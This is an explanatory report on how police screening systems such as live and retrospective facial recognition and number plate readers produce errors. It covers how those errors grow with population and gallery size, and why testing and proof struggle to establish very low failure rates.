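# Automated decision systems in policing: how errors scale, what can be verified, and who should decide

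## How police screening systems work and how their errors are counted

Automated decision systems in policing are devices and programs that screen people, vehicles, sounds or records and single out the few that may need police attention. Some are old, like the speed camera and the roadside breath tester. Others depend on machine learning, and police forces are still rolling them out. The main kinds are:

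- Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a list of people the police want to find, in real time.
- Retrospective facial recognition searches a store of photographs, after the event, with a picture of someone the police cannot name.
- Number plate readers photograph passing vehicles, turn the plate into text and look the text up in lists of stolen or wanted vehicles.
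- Gunshot sensors are networks of microphones that pick out sounds resembling gunfire and estimate where they came from.
- Passenger screening programs check travellers' booking and identity records against watchlists or risk rules.
- Crime and risk prediction software uses past records to score places by the chance of a crime there, or people by the chance that they will commit or suffer one.
- Measuring devices such as breath testers and speed cameras turn a physical quantity into a number, which police compare with a legal limit.

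A screening system raises an alert when a person, vehicle, sound or record fits its criteria closely enough. Facial recognition has well-developed terms for alerts and their errors, so it is a convenient example to follow from start to finish.

### From the camera to the police officer

Picture a police van on a shopping street with a camera on its roof, and a woman walking towards it.

Before a deployment, officers draw up a watchlist, a set of photographs of people they are seeking. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for police in England and Wales, describes the watchlist as normally a small part of a much larger image collection, compiled for that deployment. Mistakes can already enter at this stage, for example if a photograph is filed under the wrong name or the list includes someone whose warrant a court has since withdrawn.

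The system can screen faces only in the "zone of recognition", the space in front of the camera where imaging conditions are good enough. This zone is usually smaller than the camera's field of view, so a person can appear on the video without being screened. Inside the zone, the software detects a face and converts its features into a template, which is a list of numbers. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) tested models that use 512 numbers. Glare, rain, a head covering or a glance down can all spoil the result. In dense crowds, the software may also miss people because it analyses only a set number of faces in each video frame.

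The system then compares each face with the templates on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. Each product has its own scale. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the match setting in some police live systems. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) summarises a different product's results at a setting of 55. Neither figure is the percentage chance that two pictures show the same person, and only testing reveals how often strangers score that high. A low score cannot rule anybody out, because it can come from a poor picture of the right face as well as from two different faces, as Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) point out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, an evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and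 Technology (NIST).

The threshold setting is the score above which the software raises an alert. Raising it reduces the number of people wrongly flagged to officers but lets more wanted people pass undetected. The Home Office's guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), leaves this balance to the police, who must also consider their duty to treat people equally.

If the woman's score clears the threshold, the system sends her picture and the watchlist picture to an operator and to officers on the street. They compare the two and decide whether to approach her, a step that the College calls adjudication. They must decide quickly because she is still walking. If an officer stops her, a conversation or an identity document may settle who she is. Officers then follow ordinary police procedure, which can include arrest. Officers can err by stopping a stranger or by dismissing a correct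 alert. But they cannot catch a miss, because a wanted person who raises no alert never appears on their screens.

Other systems follow similar steps. In a plate reader, the score may be the software's confidence in each character it reads. A gunshot sensor classifies a bang as gunfire, a firework or exhaust before anyone sends a patrol car. A breath tester compares its reading with a limit set by a legislature, so the police do not choose the threshold. Crime prediction differs because the event has not happened yet. An officer who receives a prediction has nothing to compare it with, unlike an officer who has two photographs.

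### Finding a known person and naming an unknown one

Live and retrospective facial recognition share most of their technology, and people often confuse them in public debate. Police use live recognition to check whether someone on a watchlist is present. They use retrospective searches to identify an unknown person from an existing image, such as one from a shop's camera or a doorbell.

Nearly everyone who walks past a live camera is of no interest to the police, so a live search should return nothing for most people. Grother and colleagues describe these watchlist searches as needing a high threshold, with human review only when an alert occurs. For an investigation after the event, they describe a threshold of zero and human review every time. The software returns the closest faces in the gallery, however poor the resemblance, and a person works through them. The distinction is less clear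 in practice. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the software behind the UK's Police National Database with an adjustable list length and threshold, and assumes lists of up to 200 faces.

A search with no threshold always returns a top result, even if the person in the picture has never been in the gallery, as with a first-time offender whom no police force has photographed. According to Bhatta and colleagues, the difficulty is telling whether the top-ranked face is the right one or only the nearest one available. They suggest that a shared expression, a beard or similar lighting may be enough to rank a stranger first.

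The two uses also put different people at risk. A false alert from a live camera mainly affects the passer-by, who may have to explain herself to an officer. It can also affect the person on the watchlist, since police records may now place him on a street where he never was. In a retrospective search, the person at risk is someone whose photograph is in the database and who may not know that a search took place. Operator-initiated facial recognition falls between these two cases. An officer photographs a person who cannot or will not give a name and searches for the face with a phone app. The person is present, and the officer has other ways of checking at hand.

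### The same errors, divided by different totals

A false alert is an alert about a person or object that the system is not looking for. A miss is a target that the system screened without raising an alert. The base rate is the share of the screened population that is a target. It is usually tiny in street policing, and much of the argument about accuracy depends on this.

In a hypothetical example, a camera scans 20,010 people in a day, ten of whom are on the watchlist. The system correctly identifies nine in ten people on the watchlist and raises a false alert for one in every thousand others. Both rates come from the College's simplified illustration of how to measure accuracy.

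| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not on the watchlist | 20 | 19,980 | 20,000 |
| Everyone scanned | 29 | 19,981 | 20,010 |

The false alert rate is 0.1%, or 20 false alerts among the 20,000 people who were not on the watchlist. This is an ordinary shopper's chance of being picked out wrongly. An officer who receives an alert needs a different figure, the share of alerts that are false, which is 69% (20 of 29).

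There is a long-running dispute in Britain over whether to measure errors as the share of alerts that are false or as the number of false alerts per person scanned. *Facial recognition* (Lumley, 2019), a statistician's blog post, explains how newspapers could report that four out of five people identified in police trials were innocent while the police gave an error rate of about 1 in 1,000. Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against the technology, objects that the police could claim an error rate of 0.017% for a deployment that scanned 100,000 people and produced 17 false alerts and no true ones. The objection is sound, but testers can use the per-person rate to compare two algorithms without the result depending on how many wanted people happened to pass the cameras. The share of alerts that are false can also be small. According to POST, only 10 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077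 live facial recognition alerts in 2024–25 were false.

Lumley gives another reason not to trust the low error rate on its own. If error means mistakes per face scanned, leaving the software off scores better than using it. In the invented crowd, this is true even when every missed wanted person counts as a mistake, since there are ten errors with the camera off and 21 with it on. A single error rate doesn't show whether finding nine people was worth 20 false alerts.

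Technical reports mostly use the false positive identification rate, or FPIR. Grother and colleagues define it, for a gallery of N people and a threshold T, as

FPIR(N, T) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return at least one candidate scoring T or higher.

An FPIR is incomplete without the gallery size (N) and the threshold (T). NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* explains that lowering the threshold raises FPIR, as does enlarging the gallery for most algorithms. FPIR counts a search once, whether it returns one wrong face or fifty. A separate NIST measure, selectivity, counts the wrong faces per search, which determines how much work reviewers have. If the software returns a list of fixed length with no threshold, FPIR is 100%, because every search for someone who isn't in the gallery still returns somebody.

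The College divides false alerts by everyone who passes the camera, including people on the watchlist, and says the result is also known as the false positive identification rate. The National Physical Laboratory divides only by people who are not on the watchlist. The difference hardly matters on a busy street, where the two rates in the table are 0.09995% and 0.1%, but it would matter much more for retrospective searches. If police ran 100 searches, 50 of them for people in the database, and five of the other 50 returned a wrong face above the threshold, the rate would be 5% by the College's method and 10% by the Laboratory's.

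The error rate also depends on when errors are counted. The College distinguishes a false alert, which the operator rejects after looking at the images, from a confirmed false alert, which an officer discovers only after speaking to the person. If the operator in the example rejects 12 of the 20 false alerts and keeps all nine true ones, officers stop 17 people, eight of them wrongly. So 69% of alerts are false, but 47% of stops are mistaken.

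Police can count false alerts after an ordinary deployment, but they can't count misses. To know that the system missed one wanted person in ten, they would have to know that ten walked past. Such independent knowledge of the correct answer is called ground truth. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) says that the only way to measure the hit rate is to seed the crowd, which means putting volunteers or staff on a special watchlist, sending them past the camera and comparing the number of passes with the number of alerts.

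### Statistical error, faults and wrong data

The errors described so far occur even when the system is working properly. If police stop a driver because a plate reader flagged her car as stolen, the cause might be something other than these errors, and she could not tell what it was from the driver's seat.

A plate reader may mistake an 8 for a B because there is mud on the plate. This is a statistical error, the kind a device makes at some rate even when it works as designed. Facial recognition makes such errors because the scores of the right people and the wrong people overlap. Ageing and poor pictures lower the scores of true matches, and twins and lookalikes can score highly as false ones, so no threshold separates the two groups cleanly. Police can raise the threshold to get fewer false alerts but more misses, or lower it for the opposite effect. A better algorithm can reduce both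 kinds of error. Testers can estimate how often these errors will occur, but not whom the next one will affect.

A software update might cause a plate reader to drop the last character of every plate. This is a fault, meaning that the system no longer works as designed, and an error rate measured in a laboratory before the update does not account for it. Hardware can also have faults. A badly calibrated breath tester, for example, reads high for every driver. Engineers call a defect a common-mode fault when it produces the same error in every case it affects. Repeating the measurement on the same machine does not reveal the error, because the second reading will be wrong by the same amount and will seem to confirm the first.

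The third possibility is that the reader worked correctly and the car is still on the list because nobody removed the entry after the owner got it back last month. Better software doesn't fix wrong input data of this kind. Grother and colleagues mention similar problems in face databases, such as files that contain no face, several faces, or a face printed on a T-shirt, and people enrolled under two identities. When someone is enrolled twice, the software may find the right person under their other identity, and the test then records a correct match as a false positive.

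The remedy depends on which of these has happened. Changing the threshold, for example, does not fix an out-of-date list. Finding a fault also casts doubt on earlier cases that nobody had questioned.

### Verification and authority

Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. Testers can run it on cases with known answers. For some software, mathematicians can prove that the code satisfies a formal specification. Auditors can go through the records of real use, and programmers can read the source code in search of defects. These methods reach different things. NIST, for instance, tests face recognition algorithms as sealed, compiled programs: it can measure how often they err without seeing how they work. (In biometrics "verify" also has a narrower sense, checking one face against one claimed identity, as a phone does when it unlocks.)

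What a test shows depends on the requirement it checks. The College advises that the false alert rate should be 0.1% or less in most scenarios. A tester could truthfully confirm that the invented system above meets that standard, even though more than two-thirds of its alerts are wrong. The test also would not check whether the names on the watchlist belonged there.

How much a wrong alert matters depends on what police may do with it. At one end, the system is advisory. Its output is a lead, and police act against a person only after reaching their own judgement on other grounds. The Home Office guide places British facial recognition towards this end, saying that police "never rely solely on a machine". At the other end, the output has decisive authority, meaning it is enough, in law or in practice, for police to act against someone. A speed camera that triggers a penalty notice without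 an officer looking at the photograph comes close to this.

Most uses fall somewhere in between, and the written policy does not always determine where. If an officer is allowed to reject alerts but in practice approves every one, the alerts are decisive regardless of the policy. The kind of check matters as well. Corroboration is evidence against a person that does not derive from the software's result, such as a fingerprint or a phone record placing the suspect at the scene. An officer who looks at the same two photographs that the software compared is reviewing the result, which can be useful but adds no new evidence. An eyewitness who picks the suspect out of a line-up may not provide corroboration either, if the suspect is there only because the software selected him for looking like the offender.

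## How errors and faults grow with the number of people screened

In the shopping-street example, most alerts were false because so few people in the crowd were wanted. For the same reason, most alerts are false when police screen a whole city or search a national database, and the proportion of false alerts is often even higher.

### The chance that an alert is correct

Suppose police screen n people, of whom r are wanted. The system has a hit rate of s and a false alert rate of q. On average it raises r × s true alerts and (n − r) × q false ones, so

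chance that an alert is correct = rs / (rs + (n − r)q)

This is Bayes' rule, written with head counts. Dividing everything by n gives the more common version, which uses the base rate r/n.

Now take a million people, 100 of them wanted, and a system that finds 90% of those it is looking for.

| False alert rate | True alerts | False alerts | Chance that an alert is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
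| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

Raising the hit rate barely improves the chance that an alert is correct. If the system found all 100 wanted people at a false alert rate of 0.1%, that chance would rise only from 8% to 9%. At the original hit rate, true and false alerts would be equal in number if the false alert rate were about one in 11,000, which is the hit rate multiplied by the ratio of wanted people to everyone else.

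Police can also change which crowd they scan. If the same 100 people were among 10,000 passers-by instead of a million, a false alert rate of 0.1% would produce about ten false alerts, and 90% of alerts would be correct. The choice of place and watchlist can therefore matter as much as a hundredfold cut in the software's false alert rate.

Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, writes the relation as odds. Before the alert, the odds that a given person is wanted are 1 to 9,999. The alert multiplies these odds by s/q, which is 900 when the false alert rate is 0.1%, giving about 1 to 11. A flagged person therefore has a 92% chance of being innocent. Concluding that the chance is only one in 1,000, because the system wrongly flags only one innocent person in 1,000, is the prosecutor's fallacy.

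Such alerts are still useful, because they narrow a million people down to about 1,090, one in 12 of whom is wanted. An alert may well justify a second look at the two photographs, but it is a poor basis for an arrest.

### Searching a larger gallery

In facial recognition, the false alert rate depends on the size of the gallery, because the software compares each new face with every face stored there. Let f be the chance that one comparison between two different people scores above the threshold. The chance that it does not is 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all N of them stay below the threshold is (1 − f) multiplied by itself N times, which gives

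FPIR ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^N

For small values of N × f, this is close to N × f. With f at one in a million, the results are:

| Gallery size | Chance of at least one wrong face | Average number of wrong faces per search |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 693,000 | 50% | 0.7 |
| 16.5 million | over 99.9999% | 16.5 |

So the same software, at the same threshold, rarely makes a mistake when it checks one passer-by against a watchlist of 2,000, and almost always returns a stranger when it searches 16.5 million records. But if a million people walk past the camera, the software makes two billion comparisons against that watchlist and raises about 2,000 false alerts. To bring that down to ten, f would have to be one in 200 million.

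Good algorithms can reach lower rates on good photographs. Grother and colleagues worked backwards from the error rate for whole searches of a gallery of 12 million police mugshots. At a threshold where one search in 400 for someone not in the gallery returned a wrong face, they estimated f at about one in 5 billion. At that rate, the formula gives a 0.35% chance of a wrong face in a search of 16.5 million records.

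A DNA match can be strong evidence even when it comes from searching a large database. Pollanen puts the chance of a coincidental match between standard DNA profiles at around one in a trillion or less, so a search of a million profiles would have about a one in a million chance of producing one. Forensic statisticians have disagreed for decades over whether searching a database weakens a match. Pollanen argues that the search hardly weakens it when N × f, the expected number of coincidental matches, is far below one, but weakens it greatly when that number is far above one.

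A supplier's figure for one-to-one comparison is not enough to predict how a product will perform in a large search. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) tested this on synthetic data and face data. The equal error rate, the point at which one-to-one false matches and false non-matches are equally common, stayed stable as the gallery grew, but the share of searches that ranked the right person first depended on gallery size. Keeping that share steady as the face gallery grew from 1,000 to 10,000 required increasing the number of facial features in proportion to the logarithm of the gallery's size.

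The formula also assumes that a search consists of N separate comparisons, but some algorithms adjust their scores to the size or contents of the gallery. In its iris recognition tests, NIST warns that such scores are not truly one-to-one. For these products, testers have to measure the error rate at the gallery size the police will use.

### Lookalikes and repeated alerts

Independence is the weakest assumption in the formula. The value of f is an average over all pairs of people, most of whom look nothing alike. The few pairs who are twins, siblings or unrelated lookalikes account for a large part of the errors.

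If 1,000 commuters, none of them on the watchlist, each pass a camera on 250 working days a year, a false alert rate of 0.2% produces about 500 false alerts a year. If the errors were independent, about 394 commuters would experience at least one, and hardly anyone more than three. If the only cause were resemblance to someone on the watchlist, two commuters would trigger a false alert every working day and the other 998 never would. The annual total and the error rate would be the same in both cases. Real systems fall between these extremes because errors depend both on lighting and pose, which vary from day to day, and on resemblance, which persists.

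The low average rate does not protect the two unlucky commuters. The tenth alert does not make it more likely that one of them is the wanted man, because it has the same cause as the first nine.

Grother and colleagues tested the extreme case by adding a photograph of one twin to a gallery of 640,000 mugshots and searching with a photograph of the other. The wrong twin very often scored above even a threshold set to limit false positives to one search in 1,000. The software sometimes told fraternal twins apart, most often when they were of different sexes. Twins made up 3.3% of recent US births at the time, and the researchers estimated that their 12-million-person mugshot collection contained hundreds of thousands of them. NIST also cites work on irises by John Daugman, who found a small correlation between twins' iris scores with the traditional matching method and a much stronger one with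 some newer deep-learning methods.

The average number of wrong faces per search is N × f, whether or not the errors are independent. But if the wrong faces are concentrated in searches of a few people, fewer searches contain any, and the true FPIR is lower than the gallery formula predicts. The formula then overstates how many people the system will flag and understates how often it will flag the same people.

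A larger gallery is also more likely to contain a given person's lookalike. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews several studies of this effect. In one, Pangelinan and colleagues found that as a gallery grows, the scores of wrong matches rise while those of right matches stay largely unchanged. The stranger at the top of the list therefore looks more like the person in the search photograph, which makes a later line-up containing that stranger harder for a witness to judge correctly.

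### What a higher threshold costs

In the first table, the hit rate stayed at 90% as the false alert rate fell from 0.1% to 0.001%. A better algorithm might achieve that, but a higher threshold on the same algorithm would miss more of the wanted people. Suppose it cut the hit rate to 60%. Police would then get 60 true alerts and ten false ones, so 86% of alerts would be correct. There would be 990 fewer false alerts, but 40 wanted people would be missed instead of ten. Whether that is better depends on who the 30 additional missed people are and on what officers do to the people they stop.

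Raising the threshold can abruptly increase the number of missed matches. In the mugshot tests by Grother and colleagues, the two most accurate algorithms of 2021 lost few correct matches as the threshold rose, until false positives fell to about one search in 400. Beyond that point, misses rose quickly as the threshold reached the range where the scores of right and wrong matches overlap. A growing gallery brings operators closer to that point, because they need a higher threshold to keep the number of false alerts the same.

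### Matching 15 facts out of 1,000

Some systems look for a pattern across many records instead of comparing faces. They might check whether someone's phone was near a series of crime scenes, or whether their payments resemble a fraudster's. Pollanen, a mathematician at Trent University in Canada, modelled such a system with 1,000 yes-or-no attributes for each person. In his model, an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, and the system flags anyone who matches at least 15.

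Fifteen matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because the system accepts any 15 of 1,000 attributes. The chance of matching 15 particular attributes, named in advance, is 0.005 to the power of 15, or about 3 in 10^35, but there are about 7 × 10^32 ways to choose 15 attributes from 1,000. An innocent person matches five on average (1,000 × 0.005). Using the Poisson distribution, a standard approximation for counts of rare events, Pollanen calculates that such a person has a 0.0226% chance of matching at least 15. This amounts to about 226 false alerts per million innocent people. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives about 216, so the approximation is close.

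He then asks how large a population the system can screen before it should expect to flag an innocent person. Write λ for the average number of chance matches and c for the threshold divided by λ. The critical population is then roughly

√λ × exp(λ(c log c − c + 1))

up to a constant factor. With λ = 5 and c = 3, the expression comes to about 1,500. Dividing one by the exact Poisson probability gives about 4,400, so the constant is worth including. A system that looks safe in a pilot with a few hundred volunteers can therefore be certain, for practical purposes, to flag innocent people in a city.

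Pollanen calls a system unreliable once it is likely to flag even one innocent person, which is a severe standard for a tool whose alerts are only leads. The ratio of false alerts to true ones matters more to an officer, and Pollanen treats it separately using Bayes' rule, as above.

His model does not support his further claim that, beyond a critical scale, adjusting the threshold cannot prevent failure. If the system flags people at 20 matches instead of 15, the same Poisson calculation gives about 0.35 false alerts per million, down from 226.

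A higher threshold also misses more real targets, which the main model leaves out because it assumes that everyone screened is innocent. Suppose there are 100 real targets and each matches 18 attributes on average, again with Poisson variation. A threshold of 15 would catch about 79 of them, alongside 226 false alerts. A threshold of 20 would catch about 35, with almost no false alerts. Police might reasonably prefer either, but the alerts at 20 would still be meaningful. In a later remark, Pollanen accepts that under a simple model of detection the share of correct alerts approaches 100% as the threshold rises, though the system eventually flags almost nobody.

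His argument is stronger when the threshold stays fixed as the data grow. The next table applies the Poisson calculation to a million innocent people as the number of attributes doubles twice.

| Attributes held | Average chance matches | False alerts at a threshold of 20 | Lowest threshold with fewer than one false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.35 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 10 | about 3,450 | 29 |
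| 4,000 | 20 | about 530,000 | 46 |

False alerts can increase without any change to the code. If the number of attributes grew by 50% a year, a rate Pollanen uses in his examples, a threshold of 20 would keep expected false alerts below one per million for only about nine weeks. His formula for the lifetime of a system gives 3.4 years in this case, but that is much too late to use as an expiry date. By then the average innocent person reaches the threshold, and the system flags about half the population.

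The last column shows that operators could keep up by raising the threshold more slowly than the data grow. Pollanen objects that if the threshold rose in proportion to the data, the monitored population would have to grow at an impossible rate. This seems to misread his own result. The critical population is the largest number of people the system can safely screen, and a city doesn't have to grow when that limit rises. With 2,000 attributes and a threshold of 30, the model gives about 0.25 false alerts per million. It remains unknown how many targets would still reach the threshold, which depends on whether the new data help police identify them.

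The model also assumes that a person's attributes are independent, although someone who lives near one crime scene probably passes others. To test this assumption, Pollanen built a mock screening system with 15 attributes from the census records of 30,162 people. At a threshold of six, it flagged 5.9% of them, while the Poisson model predicted 3.7%. At a threshold of eight, the model slightly overestimated the number flagged. He expects correlation to make the model much less accurate for closely spaced location data, but he describes that calculation as a heuristic, and he had no operational police data to check any of these results against.

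One of his results does not depend on extreme numbers. Two neighbourhoods each have 100,000 innocent residents, and the system flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 attributes. Residents of the first match each attribute with probability 0.5%. Residents of the second, whom the police watch more closely, match each with probability 2%. The first neighbourhood gets about 1,400 false alerts and the second about 32,300. A fourfold difference in match probability therefore produces about 23 times as many errors, a gap that a single citywide error rate would hide.

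### Independent errors and common-mode faults

When statistical errors are independent, their total across many people is fairly predictable. If 10,000 drivers each have a 0.1% chance of a wrong reading, about ten will get one, and the total will very rarely exceed 20. Repeating the test also reduces errors when a majority decides the result. If three devices test the same driver and each has an independent 1% chance of error, a majority will be wrong in about 0.03% of cases.

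Now suppose that all 10,000 readings depend on one piece of software, and that an update has a 0.1% chance of making every reading wrong. The expected number of errors is still ten, but there is a 99.9% chance of no errors and a 0.1% chance of 10,000. If the update is faulty, three devices running it would all give the same wrong reading, so the majority vote would not correct the error.

Pollanen notes that events affecting many people at once, such as a mass gathering, break his assumption that individuals are independent. He argues that this raises the chance of at least one false alert above his estimates, but it lowers that chance if each person's own risk stays the same. In the example above, at least one wrong reading is almost certain with independent errors, while the shared fault reduces the chance to one in 1,000. Dependence makes days with errors rarer, but those days have many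 more errors. If the gathering also made each person more likely to match, as it well might, the total number of false alerts would rise.

This difference affects how investigators can find errors. An auditor who checks 100 of the 10,000 readings against the truth will probably miss the independent errors, since the sample contains 0.1 of them on average. If the audit comes after a faulty update, all 100 readings will be wrong and the auditor can hardly miss the fault.

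### Faulty processors in large fleets

Hardware faults also increase with scale. The expected number of wrong results is the number of processors, times the share that are defective, times the hours each one runs, times the errors per hour on a defective one.

Programmers long assumed that a broken chip would crash, which let them ignore most of this. In 2018, Facebook engineers began investigating processors that returned wrong answers without any error message. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes hundreds of them in the company's data centres, with errors that could be reproduced.

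*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives newer figures from Google. It estimates that about 1,000 chips in every million silently corrupt data because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, and the newer platforms were not clearly better. In tests of processors already known to be defective, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every seven weeks of continuous checking.

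For a fleet of 10,000 processors running all year, this comes to ten defective chips and about 72 wrong outputs, far fewer than the 1,000 false alerts from one screening of a million people in the first example. Most of the 72 would probably not cause false alerts, since a corrupted face template is unlikely to resemble anyone on the watchlist. These rates come from data centre chips under test workloads, so they are only a rough guide to the processor in a roadside camera.

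However, the errors cluster on particular defective chips, so all the cases that pass through a bad processor are exposed to the same fault. A defective chip in a patrol car affects one crew's checks, but one in a central server that handles every search for a police force could affect anyone. Mitra and colleagues also warn that a defective chip in one machine can corrupt the work of other machines.

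Retesting the machine may not reveal the fault. A defective chip may not fail every time it runs the same program, because voltage, temperature and its internal state vary. On one widely used Google server platform, testing before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines. Engineers sent a small, hand-picked selection of suspect chips back to the manufacturers, who could not reproduce the problem in 36% of cases.

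## What testing and proof can establish about a complex system

Passing a test is weaker evidence than it may seem, for both software and processors. Testers can work out how weak that evidence is by measuring error rates.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose testers send n people past a camera, none of them on the watchlist, and the system raises no alerts. Its false alert rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance of getting through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely, so the limit is where

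(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system produces no false alerts in 1,000 trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that its false alert rate is below about one in 333. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a lower rate, testers must divide three by that rate and run that many trials without a false alert.

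| Claimed false alert rate | Clean trials needed | Eight demographic groups, tested separately | Mixed crowd in which the smallest group is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,000 | 792,000 | about 5 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 24 million | 150 million |

The last column gives the number of passers-by needed to include enough trials from the smallest group. At 20,000 people a day, as in the shopping-street example, 5 million would take about eight months and 150 million about 20 years. If the system scanned 99,000 people from that crowd without a false flag, only 1,980 of them would be from the smallest group, which puts an upper bound of one in 660 on that group's own error rate. The overall figure could be excellent even if the system wrongly flagged members of that group many times more often than everyone else.

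Testing more groups also raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. If all eight groups had a true rate right at the limit, each would have a 5% chance of a clean run, and the chance that at least one passed would be about a third. To keep that overall chance at 5%, testers would need about 167,000 clean trials per group instead of 99,000.

A test that allows no errors can also fail good systems. A system with a true rate of one false alert in 100,000 trials is three times better than the first claim in the table, yet it has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alert in 99,000 trials. Testers can allow one error if they decide to before the test begins, but they then need about 157,000 trials to support the same claim.

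All these figures assume independent trials. A hundred volunteers who each walk past 990 times do not supply 99,000 independent trials, because a volunteer who resembles nobody on the watchlist will keep passing without an alert. The same arithmetic applies to misses, but testers need fewer trials because police tolerate a higher rate of misses than of false alerts. To show that a system misses fewer than 1% of wanted people, testers need 300 passes by volunteers who have been added to the watchlist, with no misses.

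### Why testing cannot reach the lowest failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before police did. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight, and aircraft increasingly depended on software. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours, which is more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

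Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't improve reliability enough, because the faults that cause failures most often are removed first and later fixes help less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a military-style command and control system. At the 40th failure, the total test time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times, so test time had grown faster than the time between failures. The paper also cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Testing is unlikely to reveal any particular fault of this kind, but a program with hundreds of them, installed at thousands of sites, will keep failing somewhere.

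Littlewood and Strigini put the same limit in another form. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for a further t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000.

Most police systems don't need the reliability of a flight control computer, and neither paper rules out testing to support more modest claims. The time needed also depends on how much faster the system can run in testing than in normal use. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handled only one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, they could demonstrate their one-in-a-billion requirement in 1.3 years. Aircraft controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so fast testing offers little help with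 them. It is more useful for face recognition, because a computer can compare stored photographs far faster than people walk past a camera van.

In the earlier example, a camera checking a million passers-by against a watchlist of 2,000 needed a false match rate of one in 200 million per comparison to keep false alerts down to ten. By the rule of three, showing that rate with 95% confidence takes 600 million comparisons without a false match. Photographs of 35,000 different people make about 612 million pairs, so the test is feasible in principle. But the rule assumes that the comparisons are independent, and these are far from independent because each person appears in 34,999 pairs. The photographs may also look nothing like the pictures from the van.

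Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The doubt is then about the test itself, particularly the "oracle", which is the method testers use to decide whether each answer was right. In face recognition the oracle is a set of identity labels. If one label in 100,000 is wrong, testers can't use those labels to confirm an error rate of one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini also held that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it, and they rejected the common reading that their first paper had set a fixed numerical limit.

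### Using other evidence to strengthen a test

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it, such as who wrote it, how simple it is and how similar programs have performed. Bayesian methods let them combine this knowledge with the test results, and conservative versions do this with as few assumptions as possible.

For example, suppose engineers are 90% sure that a program for deleting old records has no faults, and assume nothing about how often a fault would cause a failure if there is one. They then see 1,000 clean runs. For any failure rate p, the chance of 1,000 clean runs followed by a failure is p(1 − p)^1000, which is highest, at about 0.00037, when p is about one in 1,000. Multiplying that maximum by the 10% chance of a fault, and dividing by the chance of 1,000 clean runs, which is at least 90%, gives a chance of failure on the next run of at most one in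 24,000. The rule of three, which gives a slightly different kind of bound, would support only one in 333 from the same runs.

Nearly all of that improvement comes from the initial 90%, so the engineers have to justify it. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. An observer who starts with no opinion should give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes would give 92%, which is enough for the example. But someone would have to know that all ten earlier programs were free of faults and that the new one was the same kind of job. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are.

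For a face matcher the argument cannot start at all, because everybody knows in advance that it will make mistakes.

Another approach is to build several versions of a program and let them vote, but programmers find the same things difficult, so the versions can fail together. Butler and Finelli show why voting would be attractive if failures were independent. With three versions that each fail once in a million runs, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. They also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and coincident failures were far too common for the versions to be independent. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, still finds clear evidence that using diverse versions makes a system somewhat more reliable.

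Requiring two systems to agree can reduce errors much less than people expect. For example, two face recognition products might each wrongly flag one passer-by in 1,000, with the police acting only when both agree. If the products' errors were independent, there would be one false alert per million passers-by. But if a tenth of the people wrongly flagged by the first product are lookalikes whom the second also flags, the rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. That is still a tenth of the rate for one product alone, so the second product may be worth paying for.

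Long use in the field is the most direct evidence because it involves real inputs, but it comes late. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Years of good service had shown that ordinary faults were rare but had not ruled out a fault that many switches shared. For live facial recognition, field use also doesn't show how many people the system should have matched but missed.

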